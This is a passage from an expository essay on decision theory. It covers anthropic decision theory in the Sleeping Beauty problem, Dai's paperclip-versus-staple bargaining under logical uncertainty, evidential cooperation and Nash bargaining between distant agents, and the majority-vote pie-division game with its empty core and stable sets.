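1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2,

which is positive for any price below £2/3. The same holds if she wants to maximise the total welfare of her copies.

Now suppose she wants to maximise their average welfare. On tails each copy gains 1 − *x*, so the average gain is also 1 − *x*, and the plan is worth

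1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1/2 − *x*.

She should buy only below £1/2. A selfish bettor considering a single waking would pay up to £2/3 under SIA and up to £1/2 under SSA, but Armstrong derives both prices from the coin's ordinary odds alone.

Armstrong gives an example in which one woman has a reason to average her own gains over two days, which may otherwise seem strange. She takes her winnings as chocolate, eats it at once and values only the memory of eating it. She wakes again a week after the experiment, and because of the drug she remembers only one serving even if the coin landed tails.

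The averaging price also depends on how many other people she includes. If she cares about Ω others who exist whichever way the coin falls, her highest price is

2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω)

pounds. This is £0.50 if there are no others and about £0.65 if there are ten, and it approaches £2/3 as the number grows. SSA gives the same figures for the probability of tails when the reference class includes the same bystanders. Armstrong therefore compares the choice of a reference class to the choice of whom to care about.

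### Two kinds of selfish Beauty

In 2011 Armstrong concluded that a selfish Beauty should pay up to £1/2. In his 2017 paper he distinguishes two kinds of selfishness, only one of which leads to this price. He calls the two possible copies Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist on tails, but only one exists on heads, and it is equally likely to be either.

A physically selfish Beauty cares about Beauty alone, so a world that contains only Snow White is worth nothing to her. A psychologically selfish Beauty counts Snow White as herself in that world, because Snow White has exactly the same mind. But when Beauty and Snow White both exist, she cares only about her own gains.

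The table gives Armstrong's payoffs from Beauty's point of view if every copy pays £*x*, followed by the expected value and the highest price worth paying.

| | Total welfare | Average welfare | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads, Beauty exists (1/4)** | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| **Heads, Snow White exists (1/4)** | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| **Tails, both exist (1/2)** | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
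| **Expected value** | 1 − 3*x*/2 | 1/2 − *x* | 1/2 − 3*x*/4 | 1/2 − *x* |
| **Highest price** | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The physically selfish Beauty's expected value is half that of the Beauty who cares about total welfare, so both stop buying at the same price. The factor of two matters only if Beauty has mixed motives. She pays up to £0.60 if she weights total welfare and psychological selfishness equally, and up to about £0.57 if she weights the two kinds of selfishness equally.

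In ordinary life the two kinds of selfishness coincide, because each person has only one body and one continuous stream of memories. Armstrong thinks the concept of selfishness isn't stable, and that agents who can redefine their own selfishness will have a reason to. He would also rather infer who counts as the same person from what an agent cares about than the other way round.

The distinction matters for the Presumptuous Philosopher, Bostrom's thought experiment against SIA. In Armstrong's version, two universes are equally probable. The smaller contains one such philosopher, and the larger contains a trillion trillion. A philosopher who uses SIA will bet at a trillion trillion to one that he lives in the larger universe. Armstrong argues that an altruist who cares about total welfare is right to accept those odds, because a win in the larger universe benefits a trillion trillion people,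 but that a selfish philosopher should bet only at even odds. By Armstrong's own definitions, the claim about selfish philosophers is true only of psychologically selfish ones. A physically selfish philosopher would almost certainly not exist if the universe were small, so he gives little weight to losses there and accepts the same odds as the altruist.

### Three principles

Armstrong derives the coupon prices from three principles. Under one of them, "anthropic diachronic consistency", an agent can commit to a future decision unless her later self forgets the commitment or has different preferences. On Sunday, Beauty can commit to a price for both days. On Monday, she can't commit to a price for Tuesday, because the drug will make her forget the commitment.

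He calls the principle that a problem's origin makes no difference "irrelevant outside details." He imagines that Beauty has also forgotten everything before Monday, and that someone offers to sell her those memories back for long enough to help her decide. It seems she shouldn't buy them, because nothing in them would affect her decision.

"Irrelevant inside details" concerns the link between copies. Suppose two problems have the same set-up and allow the same linked decisions, each of those decisions gives each agent the same utility in both, and everyone knows this. Then the agents should make the same decisions in both problems.

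| Beauty's aim | Highest price | If Beauty exists before the experiment | If an incubator creates the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cause, or total welfare** | £2/3 | Consistency | Consistency, outside details |
| **Average welfare** | £1/2 | Consistency | Consistency, outside details |
| **Physically selfish** | £2/3 | Consistency, inside details | All three |
| **Psychologically selfish** | £1/2 | Consistency, inside details | All three |

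Consistency alone doesn't cover selfish copies, because each wants the money for herself, which makes their preferences differ. Armstrong therefore compares a psychologically selfish Beauty with an averaging Beauty, to whom consistency does apply. The two get the same payoffs in every world, so by the principle of inside details the selfish Beauty should also pay £1/2.

The argument is weaker for physical selfishness. Halving the total-welfare payoffs gives −*x*/2 in each of the two heads worlds, but a physically selfish Beauty gets −*x* in one and 0 in the other. Only the averages match, and Armstrong's principle as he states it requires the same utility for each outcome. The argument therefore also needs a rule that lets him merge the two worlds.

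Manfred found a related problem with the 2011 version of the principle. He imagined a second coin toss that spreads the copies over different worlds. Two heads lead to a world with one person, heads then tails leads to an empty world, and each of the two remaining results leads to a world with one person. Someone who wants to maximise average welfare now values buying at

1/4 × (−*x*) + 1/2 × (1 − *x*) = 1/2 − 3*x*/4,

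and pays up to £2/3. The individual payoffs are still −*x* on heads and 1 − *x* on tails, so the principle seemed to require the old price of £1/2. Armstrong responded by adding the condition that the two problems have the same possible worlds with the same numbers of people in them. Manfred's calculation is the one that a physically selfish Beauty makes in the 2017 table, where the world that contains only Snow White is worth as little to her as an empty one.

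### When a selfish copy learns where she is

Dai asked Armstrong about a selfish copy from an incubator who learns that she is in Room 1. The incubator fills only Room 1 on heads and both rooms on tails. Somebody now offers her a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Before she knew her room, she would have valued a plan to buy the ticket in Room 1 at

1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x*/2 = 1/2 − 3*x*/4,

because on tails there was a 1/2 chance that the other copy would be the one to pay. She would have committed herself to any price below $2/3. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, Armstrong values the ticket at 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x*, so she pays only up to $1/2. He explains that the news changes her preferences as well as her information. She used to average over the two rooms, and now she cares only about Room 1.

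Dai thought that this reasoning gave absurd results in simpler cases. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin and tells 99 of 100 people the true result and the other person the opposite. A selfish person who hears "heads" should presumably pay up to $0.99 for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. But if she averages only over the people who hear "heads", as the copy in Room 1 averages only over people in Room 1, then the average gain from buying at price *x* is 1 − *x* on heads and −*x* on tails, so she pays no more than $0.50. Dai added that in an infinite universe, where everything that can happen happens somewhere, such an agent would never change her betting odds.

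Armstrong first answered that somebody who averages over all 100 people would pay up to $0.99. When Dai pointed out that the Room 1 calculation had used the narrower average, Armstrong suggested that the agent must also account for people being much more likely to hear "heads" if the coin landed heads, which gives $0.99 again. But the same correction would change his answer about Room 1, because a copy is certain to be there on heads and has only a 1/2 chance of it on tails. Her price would go back up to $2/3, the amount she would have committed to pay, and learning her room would no longer seem to change her preferences.

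### The causal objection and the deal

A causal decision theorist may object that the principle of inside details treats the copies' decisions as linked, which she denies. Armstrong replies that causal reasoners would also want other agents, including their own future copies, to follow it. Since only selfish copies need the principle, he suggests one could see it as a deal. All selfish agents would benefit from following it and would like everyone else to follow it too.

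The coupon is a poor example of such a deal, because the copies have nothing to trade. In 2011 Armstrong wrote that the linking "has no impact" on selfish agents, who don't care what the others decide. Each copy's purchase affects only her own money, so a causal reasoner and an evidential reasoner value the coupon equally if they agree on the probability of tails. Both the causal theorist's objection and the reply to it therefore have little force here. A causal Beauty who uses SIA expects to gain about £0.07 by buying a coupon for £0.60. If the deal obliges her to act like someone who averages, she has to refuse the coupon, and she gets nothing in return because the other copy's purchases don't affect her.

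In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the copies do have something to trade, and a causal reasoner would gladly agree to a deal before being copied. Afterwards, she would still gain by breaking it. The reply gives her a reason to want the rule to exist, but no causal reason to obey it.

A deal to refuse the green rooms bet is even less secure, because even evidential reasoners would break it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an evidential twin cooperates because her choice is a sign of what the other will do. In a green room, a selfish copy's yes is a sign that all the other winners will say yes too, which is what she wants. The principle of inside details doesn't require her to refuse either, because her utilities differ from those of a copy who wants to maximise the average gain of all twenty, so the two may decide differently. The copy who maximises the average gets +$0.60 or −$2.60 from the bet,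 depending on the digit, while a selfish copy in a green room gets +$1 either way.

In the comments on his 2011 post, Armstrong acknowledges that selfish agents decide one thing before they know who they are and another afterwards, and that this leaves them open to money pumps. In a money pump, somebody profits by selling them a change and then selling them its reversal. In the rooms, an outsider could charge all twenty copies $0.90 each to cancel the bet before they see their walls, then charge each copy in a green room another $0.90 to restore it. The copies would end up with the original bet and less money. A copy who foresaw the second sale wouldn't pay for the first, but a selfish copy who already sees green walls would still pay to restore the bet, because she gains $0.10 by doing so, whatever the group loses.

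### Copies who want each other to lose

The two copies on tails may also have opposed motives, as in a case Armstrong mentions called Sleeping Anti-Beauty. Suppose each wants to maximise her own gain minus the other's. If both buy the coupon on tails, each values the result at (1 − *x*) − (1 − *x*) = 0. On heads, the only copy loses *x*. Buying is therefore worth −*x*/2, so the copies should refuse to pay anything, even though tails is at least as likely as heads under either anthropic rule.

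Armstrong notes that a psychologically selfish Beauty behaves like someone who thinks she is equally likely to be an altruist who cares about total welfare or an Anti-Beauty. On tails, the altruist's payoff is 2 − 2*x* and the Anti-Beauty's is 0, which average to 1 − *x*, the selfish Beauty's payoff in the table. On heads, all three lose *x*. The equivalence holds for any payoffs, because the average of "mine plus yours" and "mine minus yours" is always "mine". It therefore gives no independent reason to think that a selfish Beauty should pay £1/2.

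Unlike selfish copies, opposed copies care about what the other one does, so the causal objection applies fully. Suppose the coupon costs £0.40. A causal Anti-Beauty who holds the other's choice fixed expects that buying will put her £0.60 further ahead on tails and cost her £0.40 on heads. She buys whether she thinks the probability of tails is 1/2 or 2/3, and so does her copy. As a result, neither gets ahead on tails, and the only copy loses £0.40 on heads.

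Beforehand, that pair of purchases is worth −£0.20 to each copy, so both would benefit from an agreement to refuse. Consistency can't enforce that agreement, because the copies have different preferences. Beauty could use escrow in advance to make buying unprofitable. Copies from an incubator would have to trust each other to refuse, even though each would like to be the only buyer.

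## A paperclip maker and a staple maker bargaining over control

Dai (2012), in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, describes two agents whose goals have nothing in common, unlike selfish copies, which at least phrase their goals in the same way. One agent wants to maximize paperclips and the other staples. The millionth digit of pi decides which of them controls the universe.

The paperclip maker wakes up in control, and a powerful being called Omega explains why. Because the digit is odd, Omega created a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and put the paperclip maker in charge. If the digit had been even, Omega would have created a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and put the staple maker in charge. The paperclip maker calculates the digit itself and confirms that it is odd.

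| | Digit is odd, paperclip maker in charge | Digit is even, staple maker in charge |
|---|---|---|
| **Whoever is in charge keeps control** | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10¹⁰ staples |
| **Whoever is in charge hands it over** | 10²⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

The staple maker now asks for control. It argues that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed to a swap in which whoever ended up in charge handed control to the other. At that point, the paperclip maker would have expected 1/2 × 10¹⁰ = 5 × 10⁹ paperclips from keeping control and 1/2 × 10²⁰ = 5 × 10¹⁹ from the swap. But now that the paperclip maker knows the digit is odd, it gets 10¹⁰ paperclips if it keeps control and none if it hands control over.

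*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) treats the problem as a version of counterfactual mugging in which a digit of pi replaces the coin. The trade also depends on a second agent, the staple maker. Readers of Dai's post assumed it would have handed over control if the digit had been even, since otherwise the paperclip maker would have no reason to trade.

### Honouring a deal that nobody made

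In the comments on Dai's post, one participant defended paying by imagining an AI that has to write a successor, which will face counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. The AI can't calculate the digit yet, but its successor will be able to. Making the successor pay when asked amounts to accepting a favourable bet on the digit, so the AI should do it. If an AI with a good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to do, it should pay even when it already knows the digit.

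Nesov objected that the successor could calculate the digit and let its answer depend on the result. Another reader pointed out that this gives the successor no further options, because Omega asks for payment only if the digit is odd. In Dai's game, the paperclip maker likewise learns the digit by finding itself in control, so calculating it adds nothing.

Dai asked how far the staple maker's principle should go. If the paperclip maker should honour deals it would have made without knowing the millionth digit of pi, perhaps it should also honour those it would have made without knowing the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2. One reader suggested a cut-off at the moment when the agent, or its programmer, settles on a decision procedure. An agent that knew the first digit of pi at that moment but not the millionth would honour only deals about the millionth. This avoids the absurd cases, but two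 agents with different programmers may have different cut-offs, and so may disagree about which deals they would have made.

### Nesov's case for keeping everything

Nesov argued that agents who coordinate across different possibilities should set aside only the knowledge they don't share. In ordinary counterfactual mugging, one agent has seen heads and the other has seen tails, so each has to reason as if it had not seen the result in order to arrive at the same plan. But anyone with enough computing power can work out a digit of pi and get the same answer. The two agents in Dai's game can therefore both use the fact that the digit is odd. The staple maker has nothing to offer when the digit is odd, so the paperclip maker keeps control.

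On this view, an agent learns which of two possible worlds it is in by seeing a coin, while a calculation shows that one of the worlds was never possible. Nesov and the staple maker agree about the payoffs and the value of planning together, but disagree about how much knowledge to set aside before making the plan.

| What the agent sets aside | If a coin decides who has control | If a digit of pi decides |
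|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | keeps control | keeps control |
| **Whatever the agents don't all know** | hands it over | keeps control |
| **Whatever it learnt after settling on a decision procedure** | hands it over | hands it over |

Another participant replied that about half of such digits come out each way, so an agent who faces many such games does better by cooperating. Nesov answered that this changes the problem, because the agent would then be coordinating with players in other games. He said that in each single game, his agent gets everything available. He accepted that cooperation is right to the extent that one can't isolate a game from others like it, and the other participant agreed.

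It then matters how Omega picks the digit. A reader suggested that if Omega chooses a place in pi at random, the paperclip maker should cooperate, as it would with a coin. But if Omega searched for a place with an odd digit, there may never have been any chance of the staple maker being in charge.

Nesov later lost confidence in his argument. Before they know the digit, each agent values the swap at half of 10²⁰. Once they know it, one expects 10¹⁰ and the other nothing. Learning the digit therefore leaves both agents worse off than they expected, whatever it turns out to be, and this didn't sound right to him. He considered a plan shared by four agents, the real pair and the pair who would have existed if the digit had been even, but finally said he no longer knew the correct decision. Dai replied that he was in a similar state. Participants in a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research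 Institute later tried a series of ideas on a variant of the problem, and *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes the last only as one that "seems to work".

### Links that come true if both agents believe them

The swap also depends on a link between agents who are not copies. Armstrong extends his theory to such agents with "self-confirming linkings". A linking is self-confirming if, when two agents believe it, their decisions make it true. His ideal agent accepts such a linking with any agent that would do the same. It then chooses the act with the best expected result, given the linking and the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

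His example uses the coupon that pays £1 if Beauty's coin landed tails. Two agents who serve the same cause would pay up to £2/3, or about 66.7 pence, for it. Now suppose each has an independent 50 percent chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence extra, perhaps because she likes its colour. They are no longer identical, but they can still safely believe that they will decide alike at any price below 66.7 pence, where both will buy, or above 71.7 pence, where neither will.

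Between those prices, the belief that they will decide alike is not self-confirming. If both agents held it at a price of 68 pence, one who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would refuse. If neither holds it, each can count only on her own purchase. At the coin's even odds, the coupon is then worth 50 pence to her, or 55 if she likes the colour, so both agents refuse and end up acting alike.

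Armstrong compares accepting a linking to taking a mystical brand that forces its bearers to cooperate with each other. He also describes causal decision theory as accepting a different linking, under which each agent expects the other to choose as if their decisions were independent.

In Dai's game, "each of us hands over control if we have it" could be a self-confirming linking for agents who don't know the digit. That may change once they know it, depending on whether the "ordinary probability" of an even digit is 1/2 or zero, so the theory doesn't settle Nesov's question.

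Armstrong's theory is incomplete without an agreed way to divide gains. He doesn't supply one because the Sleeping Beauty problem doesn't require it. Dai's game hardly needs one either, since its two agents, unlike most pairs, are in symmetric positions beforehand.

### How much should the winners pay?

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, reviews ways to choose among agreements when the parties differ. Each starts from a fallback, also called a disagreement point, which is what the parties get if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the fallback. If *x*ᵢ is what player *i* gets from the agreement and *d*ᵢ is her fallback, it maximises

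(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*x*ₙ − *d*ₙ),

with no player below her fallback.

The Nash bargaining solution is the only rule that meets four conditions. No other agreement would make one player better off without making another worse off. Measuring a player's utility on a different scale doesn't change the result, and neither does swapping the players' names. Removing options the players would not have chosen doesn't change their choice.

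Here is an invented example. An experimenter offers a bet to twenty selfish copies who will wake in green or red rooms. Ten of them, the favoured copies, each have a 0.9 chance of a green room. The other ten, the unfavoured copies, each have a 0.1 chance. A copy in a green room gains $3 and a copy in a red room loses $1. The copies know which group they are in but have not yet seen their walls, and the bet goes ahead only if both groups agree. A favoured copy expects

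0.9 × $3 − 0.1 × $1 = +$2.60,

and an unfavoured copy expects

0.1 × $3 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.60.

The unfavoured copies will refuse unless the favoured ones pay them. If each favoured copy pays *t* dollars to an unfavoured one, the favoured copy gains 2.60 − *t* and the unfavoured copy gains *t* − 0.60, so both benefit from any payment between $0.60 and $2.60. The product of the gains is greatest at *t* = 1.60, which leaves every copy with an expected $1. The copies must commit to the payment before they see their walls, because a favoured copy who sees green would want to keep all $3.

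Maximising the total doesn't determine the payment, because each pair of copies gets $2 between them whatever *t* is. Some other rules determine it, as does the Nash solution with a different fallback.

| Rule | Fallback (favoured, unfavoured) | Payment | Favoured copy expects | Unfavoured copy expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash solution** | $0, $0 | $1.60 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| **Pay only enough to cover the loss** | $0, $0 | $0.60 | $2.00 | $0.00 |
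| **Nash solution weighted 3 to 1 for the favoured** | $0, $0 | $1.10 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| **Nash solution** | $1, $0 | $1.10 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| **Nash solution** | −$3, $0 | $3.10 | −$0.50 | $2.50 |

In the weighted version, each player's gain is raised to its own exponent, so the two sides split the $2 in proportion to their bargaining power. A better fallback can also increase a player's share. If each favoured copy has another offer worth $1, she can demand more.

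In the last row, the unfavoured copies can make each favoured copy lose $3 if the talks fail. The favoured copies then pay so much that they would have been better off if nobody had offered the bet. Nash analysed fallbacks that players choose to improve their bargaining positions, and Treutlein shows that such fallbacks can lead to agreements that leave some players worse off than an ordinary equilibrium would. He doubts that threats should matter between agents who never communicate, but leaves the choice of fallback as an open problem.

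Another well-known rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the example, either side could gain at most $2 without pushing the other below zero, so this rule also recommends $1.60. The two rules differ when several players share a goal. Treutlein imagines two players who share a goal and a third with a different one, dividing one unit of utility between the two goals. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each goal half, which he thinks is unfair to the pair. The Nash solution maximizes the product of all three players' gains, which gives the pair's goal two-thirds. Under the Nash solution, copies who share a goal would therefore get more if they counted as separate players than as one.

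The Nash solution determines what the paperclip maker should do only once we specify how much knowledge to set aside. If the two agents bargain as if neither knew the digit, each has a fallback of half of 10¹⁰, and the swap gives both far more. If they bargain knowing that the digit is odd, the paperclip maker already has the most it can get, so it gains nothing from the swap.

Dai's post gives a more practical version of this choice, in which two people are building an AI together and have different goals for it. They could agree now on how much weight it will give each person's goals, but the weights will probably look wrong once they know how powerful the AI is and how efficiently it can serve each goal. Or they could let the AI apply a bargaining rule later, when one of them may have nothing left to offer. A commenter saw the same choice within a single person with conflicting values,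 who could merge them now or keep them separate until she knows more.

### Compromise between agents who never meet

Copies can pay each other $1.60 only if someone can carry the money between them. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) considers agents so far apart in a vast universe that nothing can pass between them. Some may reason alike but have different goals. If one of these agents promotes the others' goals where she is, that is evidence that they are promoting hers where they are.

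Suppose each of many agents can create either *b* units of value for herself or *c* units for each of *k* others, chosen at random. If they all decide alike, helping brings each of them an average of *kc*, so they should help whenever *kc* is greater than *b*. This holds even if the agents she helps can't help her in return. Helping can also be worthwhile when the agents' decisions are only weakly correlated, if there are enough agents. If her cooperation raises the chance that each of a billion others cooperates by 1 percentage point, she can expect ten million more of them to do so.

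Treutlein gives an example with two agents, adapted from one of Armstrong's. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her, wherever it is spent. Bob's goal has diminishing returns in each place, where spending *s* units on it is worth √(2*s*) to him. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, so Alice gets about 11.3 and Bob about 3.85. Bob spends more than half of his resources on Alice's goal but still gains, because the first units Alice spends on his goal are worth much more to him than the last units he would have spent on it himself.

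Alice and Bob end up spending the same amount on Bob's goal because both now use the same relative weights for the two goals. Oesterheld argued that everyone in such a compromise should maximise the same weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Treutlein proves that if agents use different weights, they miss some possible gains, provided that the utilities add up across agents and each agent's trade-offs vary smoothly.

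Choosing the weights is harder. Oesterheld considers putting everybody's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 and adding up the results, but a millionaire who compromised with a beggar on these terms would give up half her resources and get very little in return. Another proposal scales the utility functions so that they all have the same variance. Treutlein constructs a game in which this makes one player give up 1 unit, and get nothing in return, so that another can gain 3.

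In one of Oesterheld's examples, no set of weights reliably helps everyone. Three players can send each other cake.

| | Owns | Value of one strawberry cake | Value of one vanilla cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 |
| **Player 2** | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 |
| **Player 3** | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 |

Maximising a weighted sum gives all the strawberry cake to one player and all the vanilla cake to one player, so at least one of the three gets nothing, unless two players tie for a flavour. In that case, the sum doesn't determine how they should share it. Some divisions benefit all three players. The Nash solution gives player 1 about 2.42 vanilla cakes, player 2 about 1.67 strawberry cakes, and player 3 the rest, for gains of about 1.83, 3.67 and 0.92 respectively. This is a reason to choose the outcome first and work out the weights from it, as Treutlein recommends.

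Oesterheld and Treutlein both set conditions for such a compromise:

- The agents use EDT, or another theory that takes account of links between decisions, and their reasoning is similar enough for one agent's choice to be evidence about the others'.
- They care about what happens in one another's regions, and can find out roughly what the others value and promote it.
- They can commit themselves to the compromise, or will never learn enough to want to change it.

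For simplicity, Treutlein assumes that there are finitely many agents, that they start with the same prior probabilities, and that each agent's utility is usually a sum of separate contributions from every region. The last assumption excludes, for example, agents who care about the average happiness in the whole universe.

The agents must also think that others with different goals are common enough. Suppose that under the compromise an agent loses 1 unit in every region where somebody shares her goal and gains 3 in every region where somebody has the other goal. If *p* is the probability that a given region belongs to the other kind of agent, she benefits only if 3*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be above 1/4. If she is certain that everybody shares her goal, she can't gain from trade. In one of Treutlein's models, the gains shrink roughly with the square of *p* as *p* gets smaller,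 a pattern Armstrong had noticed earlier and called a "double decrease".

Treutlein shows that the Nash solution can be stable among such agents. He uses Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium, which is a set of beliefs about everyone's actions under which each player's act has the highest expected utility, given what that act indicates about the others' acts. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is an example. But every agreement that makes all players better off than an ordinary equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, so the concept doesn't single out one division of the gains. Treutlein thinks that agents might settle on the Nash solution because its conditions are simple and others would probably find them too. He describes this as a judgement of psychological plausibility, not a result of game theory. He also leaves open what happens if some of the agents can do better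 by making a separate deal.

Another of Oesterheld's examples, a remote-controlled cake machine, shows why the agents need to commit themselves. One agent likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Tomorrow each can press one button to send himself one unit of cake, or a second button to send the other agent 1.2 units. The machine makes only one flavour, and today they don't know which. The table gives the values if the flavours are equally likely.

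| Plan | Value to each agent today | Strawberry lover, if the flavour is vanilla | Vanilla lover, if the flavour is vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each sends cake to himself** | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Each sends cake to the other** | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| **Both send cake to whoever prefers the flavour** | 2.2 | 0 | 4.4 |

Today they should agree on the last plan. If they learn tomorrow that the flavour is vanilla, the strawberry lover will want to break the agreement, just as the paperclip maker wants to keep control. But unlike the digit in Dai's game, this information doesn't destroy all the gains from trade, because both agents still do better by sending cake to each other than by keeping it. Oesterheld concludes that agents should commit before they learn anything that would change the terms of their compromise.

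### Agents who commit themselves too early

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto objects that agents who commit before learning more may start from different beliefs, and their commitments may then conflict. He compares this to agents insisting on different notions of fairness.

The invented bet shows how this could happen. Before they talk, the favoured copies could commit to paying at most $1.10, and the unfavoured copies to accepting at least $2.10. If only one group commits, the other gives in, so a copy in the committed group expects $1.50 and a copy in the other group expects $0.50. If neither commits, they settle on $1.60 and everyone expects $1. If both commit, they can't agree on a payment and the bet is called off.

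Suppose each group thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will stay flexible. Committing is worth 0.6 × $1.50 = $0.90, and staying flexible is worth 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $0.50 = $0.80. Both groups therefore commit and get nothing, though each followed the plan with the highest ex ante value given its own beliefs. If they had known that they would decide alike, both would have stayed flexible, but agents with different beliefs can't rely on deciding alike.

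Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, because it responds to what it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the earlier self still has to decide which discoveries may influence its later acts. If it lets its acts depend on more information, it can respond better to other agents, but they can also exploit this. He sees no rule for making this choice that doesn't depend on the agent's initial beliefs.

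Soto also doubts that agents will solve the problem just by becoming more intelligent. He argues that some tasks, such as beating a human at Go, have a fixed difficulty, while others, such as beating a copy of oneself, get harder as the agent improves. More capable agents find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a larger share.

Another reply defended "open-minded" updatelessness, which Soto describes as a search for partial commitments that seem reliably beneficial. Its defender argued that if an agent knows a specific way that keeping to such a policy could do harm, stopping in that case can be part of the policy, and that if the agent knows of none, it would be arbitrary to expect harm. This helps an agent who can foresee how a commitment might go wrong, but each group of copies in the example already foresees the conflict and merely thinks it unlikely.

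One reader proposed that agents should update on the results of calculations but not on observations. This is close to the distinction Nesov first drew, and an agent that followed this rule would keep control in Dai's game. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it wouldn't rush to commit before working out what the others will do. Soto answered that philosophers have found no sharp boundary between the two kinds of information. Even if the boundary were clear, he said, some agents might ignore it if they expected to gain by committing early.

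The reader accepted that his rule would lose some value in games like Dai's, but suggested that an agent could recover part of it, for example by building a second agent that is bound to keep its side of the bargain. Soto replied that the first agent would have to make this commitment before it had thought much about anything, and might choose badly. There is little danger of that in Dai's game, because the swap is worth ten billion times as much as keeping control and both agents assign the same odds to the digit. The danger is greater for the two groups of copies, who could gain only a few cents by committing and could lose the whole bet.

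## Ten agents dividing a pie by majority vote

The paperclip maker and the staple maker could deal only with each other. With three or more parties, some can make a deal that leaves the rest with nothing. In 2009 Yudkowsky described a puzzle of this kind, which the economist Robin Hanson had put to him at a meetup. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, so any six can take all of it. Yudkowsky listed it among the problems that his timeless decision theory couldn't solve.

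Suppose agents A to F vote to give themselves a sixth each. A and B then propose to the four agents who got nothing that those four share half the pie while A and B take a quarter each. All six do better, so they vote for the new division. But C, D, E and F now have nothing, and G and H have only an eighth each. These six can form a third majority and take a sixth each.

The table continues the voting in the same way and gives each agent's share.

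| Vote | A, B | C, D | E, F | G, H | I, J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **3** | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| **4** | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| **5** | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| **6** | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| **7** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

Six agents gain at every step, yet the seventh vote restores the first division.

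A majority can overturn any division. The ten shares add up to 1, so they average 0.1. The six smallest can't have a higher average than all ten, so they total at most 0.6. If the six agents who hold them vote to take the whole pie, they have at least 0.4 more to share, and each can gain at least 0.4/6, or about 0.067. For example, if every agent has a tenth, any six can vote to take a sixth each.

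Game theorists use the name "core" for the set of divisions that no group can improve on by itself. As one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out, the pie game has an empty core. Muto (1978), in *Stable Sets for Symmetric, n-Person Cooperative Games*, gives the general condition for games in which only the size of a group matters. Let *v*(*s*) be the fraction of the pie that *s* of the *n* agents can secure. The core contains at least one division exactly when

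*v*(*s*) ≤ *s*/*n* for every *s* below *n*.

Equal shares are in the core only if no group can secure more than its members' equal shares combined. Majority voting breaks this condition because six agents can take the whole pie, so *v*(6) is 1, while their equal shares total only 0.6. Requiring nine votes would break it too, since nine equal shares total 0.9. If all ten agents had to agree, every division would be in the core. Equal shares would also be in the core if each new vote destroyed 40 percent of the pie, because six agents could then share only 0.6.

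### Weaker standards than the core

If a theory must name one division and treat the agents alike, equal shares are the obvious answer. The Shapley value, a standard measure of what each player contributes, gives the same result. It is the average amount an agent adds to those already present when the agents arrive in random order. Only the sixth to arrive adds anything, because she completes a majority, and each agent has a 1/10 chance of being sixth. Equal shares may be fair, but six of the agents can still vote for a different division.

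John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory of such games, looked for a stable set of divisions instead of a single one. No division in the set outbids another, and every division outside the set is outbid by one inside it. Muto reports a theorem by Bott that identifies the only stable set that treats the agents alike. In the pie game, it contains every division that gives five agents a share *a* each and the other five a share *b* each, with *a* + *b* = 1/5. These divisions range from a tenth for everybody to a fifth for each of five agents and nothing for the rest.

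None of these divisions can defeat another, because a move between them benefits at most five agents, one short of a majority. The first coalition's division, which gives a sixth to each of six agents, is outside the set. A division with five shares of 18 percent and five of 2 percent can defeat it, because two of the six members can go from 16.7 to 18 percent while all four outsiders also gain. Equal shares belong to the set even though six agents can outvote them, because any division those six would vote for instead is outside the set.

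*Symmetric Solutions of Some Production Economies* (Hart, 1973) studies games in which any *k* of *n* agents can produce one unit. It proves that in every symmetric stable set, the *n* − *k* + 1 agents with the largest shares get equal amounts. In the pie game, *n* = 10 and *k* = 6, so this group has five agents, just enough to stop the others from forming a majority. The theory doesn't determine which five they are or how much more they get than the others.

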